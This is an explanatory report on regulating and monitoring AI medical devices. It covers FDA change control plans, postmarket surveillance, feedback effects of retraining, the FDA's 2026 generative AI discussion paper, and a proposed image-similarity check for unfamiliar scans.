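The FDA's main tool for vendor updates is the predetermined change control plan, in which a developer describes future changes when it applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. The first plans date from 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorized them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

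FDA guidance from December 2024 divides a plan into three parts. A plan for the chest-scan model might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The developer will retrain the model to read scans from one more make of scanner. The model's purpose and intended patients will stay the same. |
| Modification protocol | The developer will collect scans of 139 cancers from the new scanner and have radiologists label them. It will release the update only if sensitivity is at least 88% on these scans and on a separate set from the old scanners. It will tell hospitals what has changed. |
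| Impact assessment | Retraining could make the model worse on the old scanners. The developer explains how its tests would reveal this and how the change might interact with others in the plan. |

The protocol matters most, and small details can weaken it. If the updated model's true sensitivity on the new scanner were 85%, it would still have about a 15% chance of finding the required 123 of 139 cancers. A rule that allowed each version to be 2 percentage points less sensitive than the previous one would be worse, because sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% over five updates without breaching the plan. Comparing every version with the original prevents this.

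A plan can't add a new intended use, and it covers only changes that the developer can specify beforehand. It is therefore much better suited to adding a new make of scanner than to updating a chatbot, whose developer may not know what the next foundation model will do differently. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists changes to prompts and to how a product retrieves documents as further examples that may be hard to describe in advance. A plan also doesn't help when patients change but the software doesn't. The developer runs the tests itself, so the FDA approves the method without necessarily seeing each result before release.

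### Why monitoring is difficult

Few devices come with a public plan for monitoring them in use. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the public documents for 692 devices authorized up to 2023. Only 9% of them contained a prospective study for postmarket surveillance. Manufacturers may do more than they publish, and FDA rules require them to handle complaints, but a hospital can't tell from these documents which manufacturers monitor their products closely.

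Manufacturers must also report known harm to the FDA. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) points out that the report form has categories for malfunction, injury and death, but none for AI-specific problems such as a shift between the training data and the patients served. As with recalls, someone has to notice the harm first, so a tumour missed by both the chest-scan model and the radiologist would go unreported.

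Doctors may find the tumour only when the patient develops symptoms. If that takes two years and the developer updates the model every quarter, version 9 will be in use by the time they find a cancer that version 1 missed. The finding will then be mainly of historical interest, unless the later versions share the fault.

A hospital can look for missed tumours sooner by having radiologists reread scans that the model didn't flag. This is expensive because missed tumours are rare. Suppose a hospital scans 10,000 people a year, 1% have cancer, and the model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Of the 8,920 scans the model doesn't flag, 10 show cancer. A radiologist who reread a random 500 of these, at five minutes each, would spend about 42 hours and would probably find no missed cancers. If sensitivity had fallen to 60%, the radiologist would find about two on average, but would still have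 about a 10% chance of finding none.

The hospital could find more of the missed cancers by rereading the unflagged scans with the highest scores. If eight of the ten missed cancers are among the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged scans, rereading 500 of those would find about four. But this method is poor at finding tumours that the model confidently scores low, for example because it relies on a shortcut, so the hospital would also need to reread some low-scoring scans.

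### Models that alter their own evidence

Monitoring is harder still when a model changes the outcomes used to judge it. Suppose an intensive care model predicts that a group of patients has a 30% risk of dying. Staff act on 80% of its alerts, and their treatment halves the risk. The death rate in the group is then

r × (1 − a × e) = 0.30 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.18

where r is the risk without the model, a is the share of alerts that staff act on, and e is the proportion of the risk that treatment removes. Someone who compared the prediction of 30% with the observed 18% might conclude that the model exaggerates, although it was right and its alerts saved lives.

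Retraining on these records can harm patients. The new version estimates the risk for such patients at 18%. If the hospital's alert threshold is 20%, the new version won't flag the next patient like them, staff may not give the extra treatment, and that patient's risk goes back up to 30%.

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (Vaid et al., 2023) measured how large this effect could be. The researchers used records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate hospitals acting on a model's predictions, varying how often clinicians responded and how well the treatment worked. They compared models at a fixed sensitivity of 90%. After a single retraining on the altered records, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity. A new model for predicting death, trained after a kidney injury model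 had been in use, lost 8% to 15%. When hospitals used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

The simulation therefore casts doubt on the simplest remedy for an outdated model, retraining it on recent patients. Its results depend on assumptions about clinicians and treatments, and it covered only yes-or-no predictions from intensive care records. The problem should be smaller for the chest-scan model, because treating a tumour doesn't change the biopsy result that serves as the label. But the model influences who gets a biopsy, so a scan with a tumour it missed may be labelled healthy in the training data.

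*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) shows mathematically that a model can harm patients and still appear accurate. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a group of cancer patients will die soon regardless of treatment. Doctors withhold treatment, the patients die, and the prediction looks correct in the records. A hospital that monitored only the model's AUC would not detect the harm.

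Vaid and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have to record how they use a model. If the records include which patients had an alert and what staff did next, an analyst can try to estimate what would have happened without the alert. This is difficult because staff respond to some alerts and ignore others for reasons that the records may not contain. Randomly withholding some alerts would give a clearer answer. Withholding them is ethically defensible while nobody knows whether the alerts help, but much less so once there is good evidence that they do.

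### Alarms with a known error rate

Even with good data, a hospital has to decide when a drop in performance is more than chance. Suppose it tests a model every month and uses a rule that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With 100 models, it could expect about 60 false alarms a year, and its staff would soon stop investigating them.

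*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin and colleagues, 2025) argues that monitoring should use formal tests with stated error rates and as few labels as possible. It treats changes in the data separately from declines in performance. This distinction is useful because a hospital can often detect a change in the data easily, as with the counts of sepsis alerts, without knowing whether the model has become less accurate.

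One long-established method for such checks is the cumulative sum, which adds up small deviations so that a lasting change stands out from one unusual month. The small hospital that scans 1,000 people a year would expect about 9 flags a month from the chest-scan model. It could calculate

S = max(0, previous S + flags this month − 12)

and investigate when S reaches 10. In a normal month the sum stays at or near zero. If a new scanner raised the number of flags to about 17 a month, S would grow by 5 each month and set off the alarm after about two. Chance alone would seldom do so.

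A loss of sensitivity is still hard to detect from the number of flags. But with formal monitoring, a hospital can estimate how large a decline it could detect and how long that would take. If the disease is rare, a small hospital may not be able to detect the decline in time.

### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI makes all of these problems worse, because its answers vary and a single product may handle many tasks. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on August 18, 2026, sets out possible responses and has 26 questions for the public. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose any change in regulation. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Covington notes that formal policy could be months or years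 away, since the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI led to key guidance only years later.

Whether any generative AI device is on sale in the United States depends on how the term is defined. The Medical Futurist counted none by September 2026, but Innolitics says that UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, uses a language model to handle the conversation, with a fixed protocol running behind it.

**Risk on two axes.** The FDA would first ask what a product does and how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone. The activity axis runs from giving information, such as a risk score for heart disease, through directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision and finally acting alone. The other axis runs from limited to severe consequences. Innolitics gives examples from the paper:

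| Activity | Less serious consequences | More serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Directing action | Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advising whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acting alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" to an answer would not necessarily make it less directive. The FDA also recognizes that a conversation may begin with general information and end with instructions, and that sending too many people to emergency departments can cause harm.

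The scheme is a sensible way to decide which products need the most evidence, but it is incomplete. Covington points out that the FDA doesn't explain how much testing each part of the grid would require or how the grid fits its existing device classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. The Chamber worries that sharp boundaries would encourage manufacturers to design products around the categories instead of the actual risk.

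Traditional software testing tries a representative sample of inputs, but the FDA says that for generative AI "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The agency is therefore considering an approach loosely modelled on how physicians qualify. Testers would first run the product through benchmarks in ten areas, such as recognizing emergencies, staying within its intended use, calculating doses and giving consistent answers to reworded questions. They would test the finished product as hospitals would use it, not just the foundation model.

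Clinical confirmation would follow, because a benchmark may not predict how a product behaves with real patients. The developer could run the product on past patients' records, run it in silent mode, have it talk to actors playing patients, ask clinicians to judge its answers to real cases, or conduct a prospective study. Riskier products would need stronger evidence, but many products would not need a prospective study.

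The analogy with physicians has limits. A medical graduate who passes an examination has also spent years with patients, and examiners can assume a good deal of common sense. A model may pass the same examination and then fail when a patient describes a symptom in an unusual way. The Chamber objects to the word "competency" for this reason and wants tests of specific tasks. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the two steps are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. She considers a more basic question unanswered: how, before setting a passing score, a developer should specify what a product with such varied outputs is supposed to do.

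The FDA also asks whether independent third parties could run benchmarks, maintain the test data or judge the answers, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Using third parties in this way would revive part of CHAI's plan for testing laboratories, with a regulator's backing.

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks at authorization if the manufacturer monitors the product closely afterwards. The manufacturer might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of answers and watch for declining performance. Judging updates against the original benchmark results would prevent the gradual decline that a change control plan can allow.

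Innolitics, whose clients would benefit, regards this as the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one population and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything, while monitoring can catch failures that no earlier study could predict. This is a strong argument for monitoring but a weaker one for doing less testing before sale, because the errors that monitoring finds have already harmed patients.

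Suppose clinicians review a random tenth of a product's answers and recognize every serious error they see. The chance that they miss all of the first n serious errors is 0.9ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when n is 28. So about 28 patients could receive a seriously wrong answer before the reviewers were 95% likely to have seen one. This number is the same whether serious errors occur in 1% of answers or 0.01%. Errors on that scale may be tolerable for a product that recommends acne cream, but they are a good reason to insist on more evidence before a company sells one that starts stroke treatment by itself.

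Lenz adds that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal authority. Without the power to restrict a product promptly when monitoring reveals a problem, the agency would give up certainty and gain very little.

Because companies often can't describe the foundation models they build on, the FDA suggests a model's developer could voluntarily send the agency a confidential file. According to Hall Render, the file might describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results for different groups of patients and the developer's commitments about updates. Companies that use the model could, with permission, refer to the file in their own applications. The file would not authorize the model for medical use, and each company would still have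 to show its own product was safe and effective.

This would let a regulator review information that developers won't publish, and one file could serve many products. A commitment to announce updates would directly address silent changes. But hospitals wouldn't see the file, and the FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" (quoted by Innolitics). A company with hundreds of millions of ordinary users may not find a few medical products worth the effort. Device makers could create an incentive by choosing only foundation models with a file, if enough good models had one.

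### Who should monitor, and who should pay

The discussion paper received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing hospitals and doctors asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

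The American Hospital Association submitted recommendations on October 19, 2026, the last day for comments. It had already stated its position on monitoring in a December 2025 letter, which answered an earlier FDA request covering all AI devices. In that letter, it wrote that vendors "must be responsible for the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell". It argued that hospitals often can't see inside a model and that many rural hospitals lack the staff to monitor one. It asked for standards for what vendors should measure, when they should investigate and what they should report to users. It also suggested training, technical help and possibly grants for hospitals with few resources.

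Manufacturers resisted new duties in their replies to the same request, MedTech Dive reported. AdvaMed, a device industry group, said existing quality rules provide for surveillance. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association wanted special monitoring only in special circumstances and suggested that locked models might not need any. Experience with sepsis alerts during COVID-19 is a good reason to reject that suggestion. Patients wanted monitoring results made public and burdens such as extra appointments and distress measured.

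There is a good practical case for giving manufacturers most of the work. A manufacturer with 100 small hospitals as customers could collect scans of the 139 lung cancers needed for a test in about seven weeks, while one such hospital would need almost 14 years. Confirming the diagnoses would take longer. But the manufacturer doesn't have the follow-up records needed to identify missed tumours, and it has a commercial reason not to search for them thoroughly. Hospitals would have to supply the outcomes, and someone independent should be able to check the analysis.

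Hospitals would still bear some of the cost because, as the association notes, vendors have often passed application fees on through higher prices. But one monitoring programme for all of a product's buyers is much cheaper than a separate one at each hospital. Grants would shift some of the remaining cost to taxpayers, which seems fair for rural hospitals whose records would help protect patients elsewhere.

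Targeted surveillance would limit the total workload. If rereading scans takes 42 hours a year for one imaging product, a hospital would need two full-time radiologists to do it for 100. It could instead reserve this work for products whose errors can cause serious harm, and for the months after an update or a new scanner. For everything else, it could track simple measures such as the share of patients flagged. The hospital association, the device makers and the American Medical Association (in *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*) all favour some form of risk-based oversight, though they disagree about who should carry it out.

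Deciding which products are low-risk is the weak point. The hospital association would exempt decision-support tools that a clinician reviews independently, but that review often failed in the experiments with planted errors. Random checks on products classed as low-risk would show whether their exemptions were justified.

Risk also depends on what care patients would get without the product. ATA Action, a telehealth lobbying group, wants the FDA to compare AI with the care patients could realistically get, which in some rural areas means a wait of months or no care (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). Suppose a triage tool recognizes 80% of emergencies and a physician recognizes 90%, but only 60% of patients can reach a physician in time. Physicians would then catch 54% of emergencies, so the less accurate tool would do more good. Physicians would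 do better than the tool in a city where nearly everyone can see one promptly, and they could do better in the rural area too if a new clinic opened there. A monitoring plan would therefore have to track access to care as well as the model's accuracy.

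## A proposed check on each patient's image

Monitoring finds a model's faults only after some patients have received wrong answers. Coleman considers certification, data review and suitability judgements too costly and too general. He proposes warning the physician before the AI reads the scan. In his Digital Similarity Analysis (DSA), software compares the patient's image with the images the manufacturer used to train and test the device. If the patient's image is an outlier, meaning it looks very different from those images, the software warns the physician.

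DSA is still a proposal. Coleman writes that the threshold for a warning still needs empirical testing, and he offers no evidence yet that the warnings would benefit patients. He suggests a pilot in the Veterans Health Administration, which serves over 9.1 million veterans at 1,380 facilities.

### How the check would work

The proposed similarity score has four parts, though Coleman gives no formula for combining them.

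| Part of the score | What it would mean for a chest scan |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the training images as a whole | How close the scan is to the general run of training scans |
| Share of training images that are highly similar | Whether thousands of training scans look much like it, or only three |
| Similarity to the test images as a whole | How close the scan is to the general run of test scans |
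| Similarity to the closest single test image | Whether at least one test scan looks much like it |

Comparing a new scan only with the average of the training scans could mislead. Suppose half of the training scans have a brightness of 20 and half have a brightness of 80, because they came from two makes of scanner. A new scan with a brightness of 50 would match the average, although no training scan looks like it. A new scan with a brightness of 80 would be 30 away from the average, although half of the training scans have that brightness. Counting the training images that are highly similar to the new scan would correct both mistakes.

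Test images count for more than training images because the manufacturer used them to measure the device's accuracy. How much a training image influenced the model depends on details that outsiders don't know, such as the learning rate and how many times the developer repeated the training. This reasoning is sound, but the score ignores whether the device got the test images right. If a patient's scan closely resembles a test scan on which the model missed a tumour, the resemblance would still count as reassuring under DSA. The manufacturer could fix this by also reporting the device's results on the most similar test images.

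A physician who receives a warning can choose not to use the device for this patient, ask for further validation of its answer, or use the answer with less confidence. This amounts to selective deployment for one patient at a time. The last choice is the vaguest because the warning doesn't indicate how much less to trust the answer.

The manufacturer's images would stay confidential. Either the manufacturer or a DSA vendor would run the software on servers that comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and hospitals would upload each patient's image for comparison. The software wouldn't copy the device's own filters, which manufacturers guard as trade secrets. Sending hospitals only the warning, and not the four parts of the score, would be sensible because a perfect match with a single test image would reveal that the test set contains that scan.

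### Which measures recognize unfamiliar images

Engineers call this task out-of-distribution detection. Coleman lists several existing measures that DSA could use. Some compare brightness and contrast, and others match shapes regardless of size or rotation. The most relevant is Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD), which Konz, Osuala and colleagues (2024) designed for medical images.

FRD describes each image with 464 numbers, covering things like average brightness, texture and fine detail. It was designed to compare two sets of images, but Konz and colleagues also used its features to score single ones:

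s(x) = ‖f(x) − m‖

Here f(x) is the list of numbers for image x, m is the average list for the reference images, and the bars stand for the distance between the two. The warning threshold is the 95th percentile of the reference images' scores, so about 5% of familiar images trigger a warning by design.

The table compares these features with those of two neural networks, one trained on everyday photographs and one on radiology images. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores as more unusual than a random familiar one.

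| Difference to detect | FRD features | Photograph network | Radiology network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI from another manufacturer's scanner | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Brain MRI taken with another type of sequence | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Spine MRI instead of CT, or the reverse | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Abdominal MRI instead of CT, or the reverse | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The breast result is impressive because the difference is hard to see. But it is less useful than it looks, since image files normally record the make of scanner. A DSA tool would be most valuable for detecting unrecorded differences.

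Konz and colleagues also used the distance from a set of healthy breast images to pick out images with cancer, and achieved a good AUC of 0.95. This could be a problem for DSA, because if a device's reference images came mostly from healthy people, patients with tumours might receive the most warnings, and their physicians might then decline to use the device.

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors on 14 datasets of cell images, surgical video and body scans. The detectors that did best on everyday photographs were often poor on medical images. The top-ranked detector had an average AUC of 0.96 on the harder comparisons, but the researchers call its results potentially misleading. It separated cells of another cancer type almost perfectly when the species, scanner and institution also differed, but did much worse when only the cancer type differed, so it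 seems to have responded more to the equipment than to the disease.

The runner-up, ViM, had an average AUC of 0.81. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it also accepted about 49% of unfamiliar ones. On the surgical dataset, which showed gallbladder operations, its AUC was only 0.55 for images of bowel polyps and eye surgery, so even images from the wrong part of the body can be hard to reject. On another group of datasets, a detector described in *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.88 for ViM.

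These stronger detectors use the internal features of the network they protect. DSA would deliberately avoid using those features, which protects trade secrets and lets one tool serve many devices. But DSA could then warn about differences that the device ignores. In the surgical videos, for example, thin smoke in the background had little effect on a network trained to recognize instruments, but a comparison of the raw images might well flag it.

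### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

A separate check is attractive because models can be very confident about things they have never encountered. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a radiology model that confidently labelled an apple-shaped object in a synthetic X-ray as a prosthesis. In Gutbrod and colleagues' tests, a network averaged 79% confidence when it identified a grasping instrument in familiar images, and 94% when it wrongly gave the same label to instruments from a different kind of operation. Software that relied on the network's confidence would have rated the wrong answers as more reliable.

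But an unfamiliar image doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer, as Coleman acknowledges. Konz and colleagues found that average performance fell on flagged images in almost all of their tasks, but averages hide variation between images. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), models that outline organs and tumours still did well on some scans from unfamiliar sources and failed on several from familiar ones. Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* that outlier detectors struggle with subtle errors on images that resemble the training data.

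A model can even perform better at a new hospital than at the old one. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on the NIH chest X-rays and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. In Hanoi, the average AUC of one network rose from 0.83 to 0.89, perhaps because the labels there were more accurate. At Stanford, its sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to less than 1%, although its AUC for that condition stayed above 0.82. The network still ranked patients well, but the old threshold was wrong for Stanford. A warning that Stanford's images looked different would not have revealed this. The remedy was to change the threshold for all patients rather than to be cautious with a few.

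The best general sign of a false alarm in that study was the margin, the distance between the model's score and its threshold. The margin separated correct findings from wrong ones with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.69 in five of six comparisons, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. Keeping only the half of one network's findings with the largest margins reduced the share that were false in Hanoi from 57% to 42%.

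Detectors work much better on groups of images than on single ones. *KS(conf)*, a study of general image classifiers, detected every change it tested using batches of 1,000 images, with at most 1% false alarms, but found that tests on single images were fundamentally limited. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* reached good detection rates with groups of up to 500 retinal images. The same similarity software might therefore be more dependable for alerting a hospital to changes in its images than for warning a physician that one patient is at risk.

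### Missed errors and needless warnings

The figures in this example are made up. Suppose 10,000 people have chest scans, and 1,000 of the scans are unfamiliar to the model. The model gives a wrong answer for 8% of familiar scans and 28% of unfamiliar ones, or 10% overall. DSA warns about 5% of familiar scans and 80% of unfamiliar ones. Within each group, the warnings are unrelated to the errors.

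| | Familiar scans | Unfamiliar scans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong answers | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |
| Warnings | 450 | 800 | 1,250 |
| Warnings where the answer is wrong | 36 | 224 | 260 |

The model is wrong for 21% of patients with a warning and 8% of those without, so a warning is informative here. But 740 of the 1,000 wrong answers come with no warning, and 990 of the 1,250 warnings are for correct answers. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar scans would miss 720 of the errors, because those occur on familiar scans.

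Most of the errors are also false alarms. If 1% of the patients have cancer and the same error rates apply to them, the model misses 10 tumours, and DSA warns about two or three of those. Spending five minutes on each scan with a warning would take a radiologist about 104 extra hours.

Researchers could test the central claim without waiting for a large pilot by running the software on past scans with known diagnoses and comparing the model's error rates on scans that trigger a warning and scans that don't. If the true rates were 21% and 8%, about 120 scans in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing that the warnings prevent missed cancers would take far more patients.

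### Judging DSA by Coleman's own criteria

DSA accounts for the individual patient better than the other remedies do. It would flag a blurred scan or an unusual chest even if the patient belonged to a well-represented group. Physicians would also have less to interpret than with a data description, because they would be warned only about outliers. But if four in five warnings are needless, physicians may start to ignore them, and they may place too much trust in answers that come without a warning.

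Coleman expects standard software sold to many hospitals to be affordable for rural ones, and he may be right. But choosing a sound threshold requires scans with known diagnoses from many hospitals and scanners, an expense much like the one he objects to in certification. The Veterans Health Administration could supply many of these scans, although most veterans are men, so they would be less useful for devices that read mammograms.

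DSA must also be updated whenever the model changes. If the developer retrains the chest-scan model every quarter, someone must rebuild the reference set and recheck the threshold each time. This would be harder for an adaptive model, because its reference set would have to include images from the patients it learned from at each hospital. Once a new scanner's images entered the set, DSA would stop flagging them, even if the model had not learned to read them well.

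The tool depends on manufacturers' cooperation, since they hold the images. Coleman argues that they would join voluntarily to reassure buyers. A manufacturer with large and varied data probably would, but one with narrow data has the least reason to take part because it would generate the most warnings. A manufacturer that ran the software itself could also keep warnings rare by setting a lenient threshold.

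Some faults would escape DSA even with full cooperation:

- **Wrong labels.** If the developer's software mislabelled a kind of scar as cancer, a new patient's scar would look familiar, and the model would probably repeat the mistake.
- **Shared shortcuts.** A model that detects collapsed lungs by finding chest tubes would get no warning about a patient with a tube, because so many training images contain one.
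- **A changed relation between image and disease.** When a new virus causes the same cloudy lungs as bacterial pneumonia, the images look familiar but the old diagnosis may be wrong.

### Passing uncertain cases to clinicians

Other systems wait until the model has answered, then accept the answers that seem most reliable and pass the rest to clinicians. They use a threshold with a statistical bound on the error rate. To set the threshold, a hospital collects cases with known answers, called calibration cases, and counts the errors among those the system would accept. It then allows for chance, since a small sample might contain few errors by luck.

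Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, applied this to a language model that takes a history, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. The same model then rates whether the collected evidence is sufficient, without being shown its own diagnosis, and the system accepts the half of cases with the highest ratings. It may do so only if the lower bound on their accuracy is at least 95%:

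lower bound = (p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of accepted calibration cases, p is the share diagnosed correctly, and z is 1.645 for one-sided 95% confidence. With 150 accepted cases, three errors give a lower bound of 95.1%, which passes, and four give 94.2%, which fails. After a failure, the system tries running each consultation five times and looking for agreement. If that also fails, clinicians review every case. Of 551 cases of common acute illnesses, half were accepted, and 98.9% of those were diagnosed correctly.

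Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, used a similar method to silence false heart-rhythm alarms in intensive care. They required 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the silenced alarms were genuine. On the test data, the system silenced 74.8% of false alarms and 1.5% of genuine ones. In a larger analysis, raising this limit from 5% to 10% increased the share of genuine alarms silenced from 2.4% to 16%, because the system silenced many more alarms in total.

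Strict bounds can require more labelled cases, or a better model, than a hospital has. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) tested five models on questions about medical images. With 1,000 labelled questions from one dataset and an error tolerance of 20%, the best ready-made confidence score could clear only 11% of the models' answers. Retraining a confidence score with half of the labels raised this to 38%. At a tolerance of 5%, no method could clear any answers. The researchers add that such a bound doesn't apply to individual answers, so it doesn't meet Coleman's demand for a judgement about each patient.

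These bounds also assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. For example, a system might be wrong for 2% of the common cases it accepts and 20% of the rare ones. If rare cases make up 5% of those accepted, the overall error rate is 2.9%, below a limit of 5%. If they make up 40% at another hospital, the error rate is 9.2% with the same model and threshold. Syed and Yasaei's bound also requires independent cases, but several of their alarms could come from the same recording.

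Qiu and colleagues measured the effect of such changes on patients with liver cancer. The system worked from written records. When the records included the radiologists' conclusions, 98.9% of the accepted half were correct. Without any imaging results, the figure fell to 84.6%. In a larger group with more cases of a rarer cancer of the bile ducts, it was 88.3%. Repeating the consultation didn't solve the problem, because the model often made the same mistake each time.

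In those tests, the system nearly always sent every case to clinicians, which was the correct response. It could do so because the researchers had recalibrated it with labelled cases from the changed population. A hospital that calibrated its system in January and received different patients in June would get no such warning until it labelled some of the new cases.

An outlier check could fill part of this gap. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* describes TRUECAM, which combines such a check with a statistical bound on a model's diagnoses of lung cancer from microscope slides. The check looks for slides outside the model's scope. DSA could similarly alert a hospital to images from a new scanner before the hospital relied on an old bound. It would help much less if the hospital began to see more patients with a rare cancer, because their individual scans might not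 be outliers.
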